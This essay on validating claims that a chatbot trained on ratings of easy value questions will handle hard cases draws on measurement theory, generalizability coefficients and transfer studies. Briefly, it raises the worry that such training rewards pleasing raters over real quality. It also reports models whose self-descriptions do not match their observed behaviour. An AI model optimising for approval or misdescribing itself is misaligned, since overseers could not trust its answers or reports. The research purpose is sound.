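People can judge the daughter's two replies, at least in part, so a researcher can investigate disagreement about them. The generalization claim also covers cases that nobody can judge. Suppose a government asks a chatbot for a 2,000-page national plan for dementia care, and someone has to decide whether it is fair to patients, families and taxpayers. No expert could follow all its effects, no panel could work through it in a weekend, and many of the people it will affect are not yet ill. A developer who trained the chatbot on ratings of short replies would like to conclude that it also produces good plans.

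### A validity argument in four steps

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed examining such conclusions by writing out every step from the scores to the conclusion and then looking for evidence for each one. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) explain in *The interpretation-use argument* that each step's claim becomes the starting information for the next, and that each step has rebuttals, or conditions under which it fails. In *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021) applied five of Kane's steps to a health literacy questionnaire, from scoring the answers to making decisions based on the scores. They write that if evidence cannot support one of the five, the whole argument is in doubt.

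Kane meant his steps as examples and not as a checklist, so researchers can adapt them. Four steps lead from ratings of chatbot replies to the generalization claim:

- *Scoring* goes from individual ratings to a group's score for a reply.
- *Interpretation* goes from the groups' scores to the construct, which is how good the reply is.
- *Sampling* goes from the replies in the study to all the replies that people could judge.
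- *Extrapolation* goes from the cases people can judge to the cases they cannot.

Agreement within a group supports scoring, because it shows that other members would probably have given similar scores. Agreement between groups supports interpretation if their biases would have led them to different answers, as triangulation requires. Neither kind of agreement supports sampling, which depends on how the researcher chose the questions. If all 200 questions came from English-speaking adults with sick parents, agreement among all four groups would not show how the chatbot advises a teenager about a friend. Extrapolation to cases nobody can judge also needs its own evidence, because all the agreement was on cases that people could judge.

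Even when each step of an inference is well supported, the steps together may not support the conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that separate studies often share a term, such as "legal reasoning", while measuring different systems, tasks or outcomes. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how the tools were built, but a preregistered evaluation found invented content in more than 17% of queries. Similarly, one study might show that stand-ins agree about last year's chatbot, and another that this year's chatbot scores well with a reward model. Both findings could be sound without showing that the stand-ins would approve of this year's replies.

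### Two descriptions that fit the same evidence

Reynolds traces the difficulty of extrapolation to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Until that date, the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colors for emeralds first examined from then on.

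Similarly, a chatbot might be described as giving good advice or as giving advice people consider good. Where raters are right, both descriptions predict the same replies, so more of these cases cannot show which is true. The predictions differ only where people are wrong or cannot tell, as with the national plan. Training gives some reason to worry that the second description is true, because it rewards a chatbot for high ratings, including mistaken ones.

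Nobody can remove this uncertainty by checking the plan directly. Khosrowi (2019) describes a similar problem in policy research, the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a result from one population to another, researchers may need to know so much about the second population that they could have learned the answer there without the first. Likewise, anyone who could establish that the chatbot's plan was fair would not need the ratings of short replies. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as how the stand-ins behave as cases get harder and how models generalize in experiments.

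### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* is the standard tool for estimating how far scores would hold up with other judges or other tasks. As *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) summarises it, the theory divides the variance of scores among sources such as raters, tasks and occasions, and then predicts the reliability of other designs. The following figures are invented. Suppose many people from all four stand-ins rate many answers, and the variance has three parts:

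- 0.40 between answers, which reflects differences that all the stand-ins see.
- 0.30 between answers as different stand-ins see them, for example when geriatricians like an answer better than users do.
- 0.60 between single raters of the same kind, including carelessness.

Averaging over *k* stand-ins divides the second part by *k*, and averaging over *n* raters in total divides the third by *n*. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the remaining variance that comes from the answers:

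0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30/*k* + 0.60/*n*)

The coefficient estimates how closely the average scores would correlate with those from a second study of the same design that used different kinds of judges. With four stand-ins of five raters each, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.075 + 0.03), or about 0.79. With 20 raters of one kind, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.03), or about 0.55. Four raters, one from each stand-in, would give 0.64, which is higher than the 0.57 from an unlimited number of geriatricians.

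A researcher who recruited only geriatricians would miss this, because they could not separate what all the stand-ins see from what only geriatricians see. The researcher would count both as real differences between answers and calculate 0.70 / 0.73, or about 0.96.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found the same kind of ceiling in a benchmark where three annotators rated the emojis that language models had generated for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the total variation, and differences between models for 0.7%. With three annotators, no number of sentences would have raised the coefficient to the conventional threshold of 0.8. Reaching it with 290 sentences would take 27 annotators. Leaving out a single annotator could move Claude 3 Haiku to first place or to last.

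The formula assumes that the stand-ins are a random sample from a large pool of possible kinds of judge. But the four stand-ins are structurally different, and researchers chose them for their particular knowledge or position, so it is unclear which other judges the 0.79 refers to.

One can instead treat the four groups as fixed and ask only whether new raters from them would give the same average. The 0.30 then no longer counts as error, and the coefficient rises to 0.475 / 0.505, or about 0.94. That figure is easier to interpret, but it doesn't cover judges outside the four groups. A more informative option is to estimate each group's variances separately, along with how far the groups' scores vary together. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for essay scores, treating the type of rater (human or AI) as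 fixed and the individual raters as a sample.

These calculations cannot detect an error that all the stand-ins share, such as a liking for fluent prose, because that error would count as part of the 0.40. The theory also does not extend to the national plan because, as Reynolds notes, it generalizes only across the conditions a study's design includes, and no study can include ratings that nobody can give.

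### Following the stand-ins as cases get harder

A researcher can still see what happens as cases approach the limit of human judgment. The test requires ranking cases by difficulty without using the stand-ins' disagreement, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Other people could, for example, count the conflicting considerations in each case or estimate how much specialist knowledge it requires. The stand-ins then rate replies at every level of difficulty, and the researcher calculates how closely their scores correlate with one another and with the model's own scores for the same replies. The table shows three invented results, each from the easiest fifth of cases to the hardest.

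| Result | Correlation among stand-ins | Correlation between stand-ins and model |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins converge | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Stand-ins drift apart | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.50 → 0.20 |
| All move toward the model | 0.49 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.80 |

If the groups agree with each other and the model continues to agree with them as cases get harder, it is reasonable to expect the model to give good answers on cases slightly harder than those in the study. If the groups agree but the model increasingly disagrees with them, that is evidence against the generalization claim. If the groups increasingly disagree with each other, their judgments no longer provide a common standard at that level of difficulty, whether because some are wrong or because the cases have several defensible answers.

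The stand-ins in the last pattern may be deferring to the model, though that pattern would look best in a study that reported only agreement with the model. The researcher should therefore compare their ratings with those of people who have not seen the model's opinion. If both groups move toward the model, it may be right, or everyone may have learned from the same sources.

The correlation can also fall because the replies differ less in quality, even if the judges are no worse. In the example from generalizability theory, the average scores of two stand-ins with five raters each correlate at 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.12), or 0.49. If the variance in reply quality shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10 for the hardest cases, the correlation falls to 0.19 even though the judges disagree no more than before. Researchers should therefore report the variances at each level as well as the correlations, or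 include some deliberately bad replies to the hard cases.

The trend ends at the last case people can rate. In *What's successful extrapolation*, Khosrowi distinguishes extending a trend beyond the data from carrying a claim into a new domain. The trend from the daughter's question may extend to harder family decisions, but a national plan differs in kind because it distributes money and risk among millions of strangers.

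### Training on easy cases and testing on hard ones

Experiments on subjects other than value questions can show whether a model that learns from easy cases does better on hard ones. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues reported the same year that reward models can generalize from easy to hard tasks even where language models trained directly on easy data may not.

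Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this in finer steps. They took six benchmarks with known answers, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and multi-step reasoning, and collected existing results from more than 4,000 language models on each. From these they estimated the difficulty of every question with the Rasch model, which educational testers use for exams:

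P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has about a 73% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups, trained a model on one group, and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after training. They did this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

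Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. Gains faded as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, training on the easiest group of questions helped with neighbouring groups, but performance dropped quickly on questions in the harder half. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. There was almost no transfer on one set of science questions, while transfer on a set of school mathematics problems was moderate in one family of models and small in the other.

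The models were small by current standards, and each trained on a single group of roughly 75 to 1,200 questions, which may leave little to learn. Difficulty also meant difficulty for language models, which barely matched difficulty for people. The closest match, a correlation of 0.56, was with answer length on one mathematics benchmark. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at −0.08 on that benchmark and 0.49 on another.

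This mismatch may explain part of the conflict with the earlier studies. Questions that people find easy can include many that models find hard, so training on them may cover more of the range of difficulty for models than it seems to. This is mildly encouraging for the generalization claim, which concerns cases that are hard for people. But a ranking based on human difficulty may also miss the point at which a model's performance breaks down. Kordi and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to fields where reliable labels are hard to obtain, which include value questions.

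### What models infer from value choices

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how models generalize from value choices, but did not sort the choices by difficulty. The researchers showed each model up to 40 choices by an imaginary user who always preferred, for example, an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is just and writes informally. These choices could have come from either a concern about harm or a liking for formal language. To separate the two, they then asked the model whether the user would choose a harm-avoiding assistant that writes informally or a just one that writes formally.

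On average, nine models picked the option that matched the value in 30% of about 105,000 trials, where guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 40% and the worst 23%. Seeing more of the user's choices made almost no difference. Explicitly telling the models to follow the value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

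The experiment is a version of Goodman's puzzle, and the models tended to generalize the surface feature instead of the value. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the user might care about formal language. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based choice is not always the reasonable prediction. People predicted that choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred, so the study has no human score on the same task. The models learned from examples in their instructions rather than through training, which might have a different effect.

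For chatbot replies, the result suggests checking which surface features accompany good advice. If raters who want the daughter to respect her father's refusal also prefer a gentle tone, a model might learn only the tone. Developers can separate the two by including, among the cases people can judge, gentle replies that ignore his wishes and blunt ones that respect them. This makes the model more likely to generalize correctly, but it works only for features someone has thought of.

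*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) concludes that training on moral questions can make a language model more consistent without improving its judgment. In the study, a model argued moral dilemmas, compared its own arguments in pairs and learned from the results. The researchers expected better arguments to produce better moral judgments, and tested this on separate benchmarks. The model served as its own judge, so the finding does not show what would happen with independent substitutes for ground truth.

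A stronger test of extrapolation needs someone who can grade answers to the hard cases. In experiments on AI debate, the experimenter often knows the correct answer and the judges do not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, tests whether weak judges can tell if a stronger model's answer is correct. On value questions, the nearest equivalent is to train a model on quick ratings of easy cases, then compare its answers on harder cases with the verdicts of well-informed judges, which stand in for correct answers. That would test extrapolation from cases casual raters can judge to cases careful judges can, which is a shorter step than extrapolating to cases nobody can judge.

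Developers can also try to avoid the extrapolation by splitting hard cases into parts that people can check, as in the protocols Bowkis and colleagues describe. People could check a national plan's budget, its legal claims and its effect on a typical family. But they would still have to weigh gains for patients against losses for carers, and small errors in the parts might add up.

### Self-reports and behaviour in 25 models

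Some evaluations replace a difficult observation with an easier one, such as asking a model how it behaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether such self-reports predict behaviour. Earlier studies found that they do not, but used personality questionnaires written for people. Contreras wrote 300 questions about habits of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked 25 models each question 30 times.

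The answers grouped into five traits, including verbosity and guardedness (a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests). The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual standards. Answers to each trait's questions agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93), and the same five traits appeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs.

He then collected 2,500 replies by the same models to ordinary requests. Three language-model judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. For each trait, Contreras calculated how well the methods agreed on which models had more of it. The table shows this agreement for three of the traits and the average for all five.

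| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average of all five | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges saw some of the same differences between models, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely matched either group's ratings. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Models that called themselves verbose also did not write noticeably more words than others (r = 0.12).

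Responsiveness, roughly the quality of a helpful and adaptable assistant, shows a further danger. Self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models, so a researcher who checked them only against the judges might have considered them valid. If a single common factor explained all three sets of scores, and each rose with it, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings would have to be at least the product of the other two correlations, about 0.32. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

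The study has other limits. Several models share a developer, so there are fewer than 25 independent cases, and the behaviour came from only 20 prompts. The reliability of people's ratings was only 0.31 to 0.62 across the five traits, although correcting for this left four of the five correlations with self-report near zero. The questionnaire's two formats also produced unrelated rankings of the models (r = −0.07). In one, models rated statements about themselves, and in the other they chose what they would do in a described situation.

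None of these traits measures the quality of an answer to a value question, and self-report is not one of the four stand-ins. But the study shows that a method can pass every internal check and still fail to match behaviour. Going from a questionnaire to ordinary conversation is a small step compared with going from a family's question to a national plan.

### What to state before collecting ratings

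Researchers who know the results can usually find an interpretation that fits them. Someone may call the ethicists biased if they disagree with the other substitutes for ground truth, but count them as independent support if they agree. Raymond and colleagues quote Kane's warning that an unclear argument leaves "potential for mischief". Stating the argument in advance helps prevent this. Three commitments matter most for the generalization claim.

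The first is each stand-in's expected bias, including its direction. For the daughter's two replies, a researcher might predict that geriatricians and tired carers will lean towards the early move, ethicists towards respecting the refusal, the panel towards whatever its briefing favours, and AI-assisted raters towards the assistant's choice. People can dispute these predictions before anyone knows which reply gets more support.

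Researchers should also state which results would refute the claim. For example, they could commit to dropping it for any level of difficulty at which the correlation among stand-ins falls below 0.3, unless the variances show that the replies differed too little in quality. They could also discount agreement with the model if it rises with difficulty only among raters who saw the model's opinion. A small pilot can help set these limits. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a pilot that varies everything likely to vary in use, followed by a check of how results change when one judge is left out. Here, researchers would leave out one stand-in at a time.

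The remaining commitment is the range of cases the claim covers. A researcher might limit the claim to questions in English from adult children whose parents have early dementia and can still state a preference. Extending it to late dementia, other languages or national plans would then require new evidence. Reynolds suggests reporting each step of such an argument as supported, defeated or unresolved instead of combining them into one score. For the daughter's question, scoring and interpretation might be supported and sampling unresolved. Good results on the first two should not hide that extrapolation to the national plan is also unresolved.
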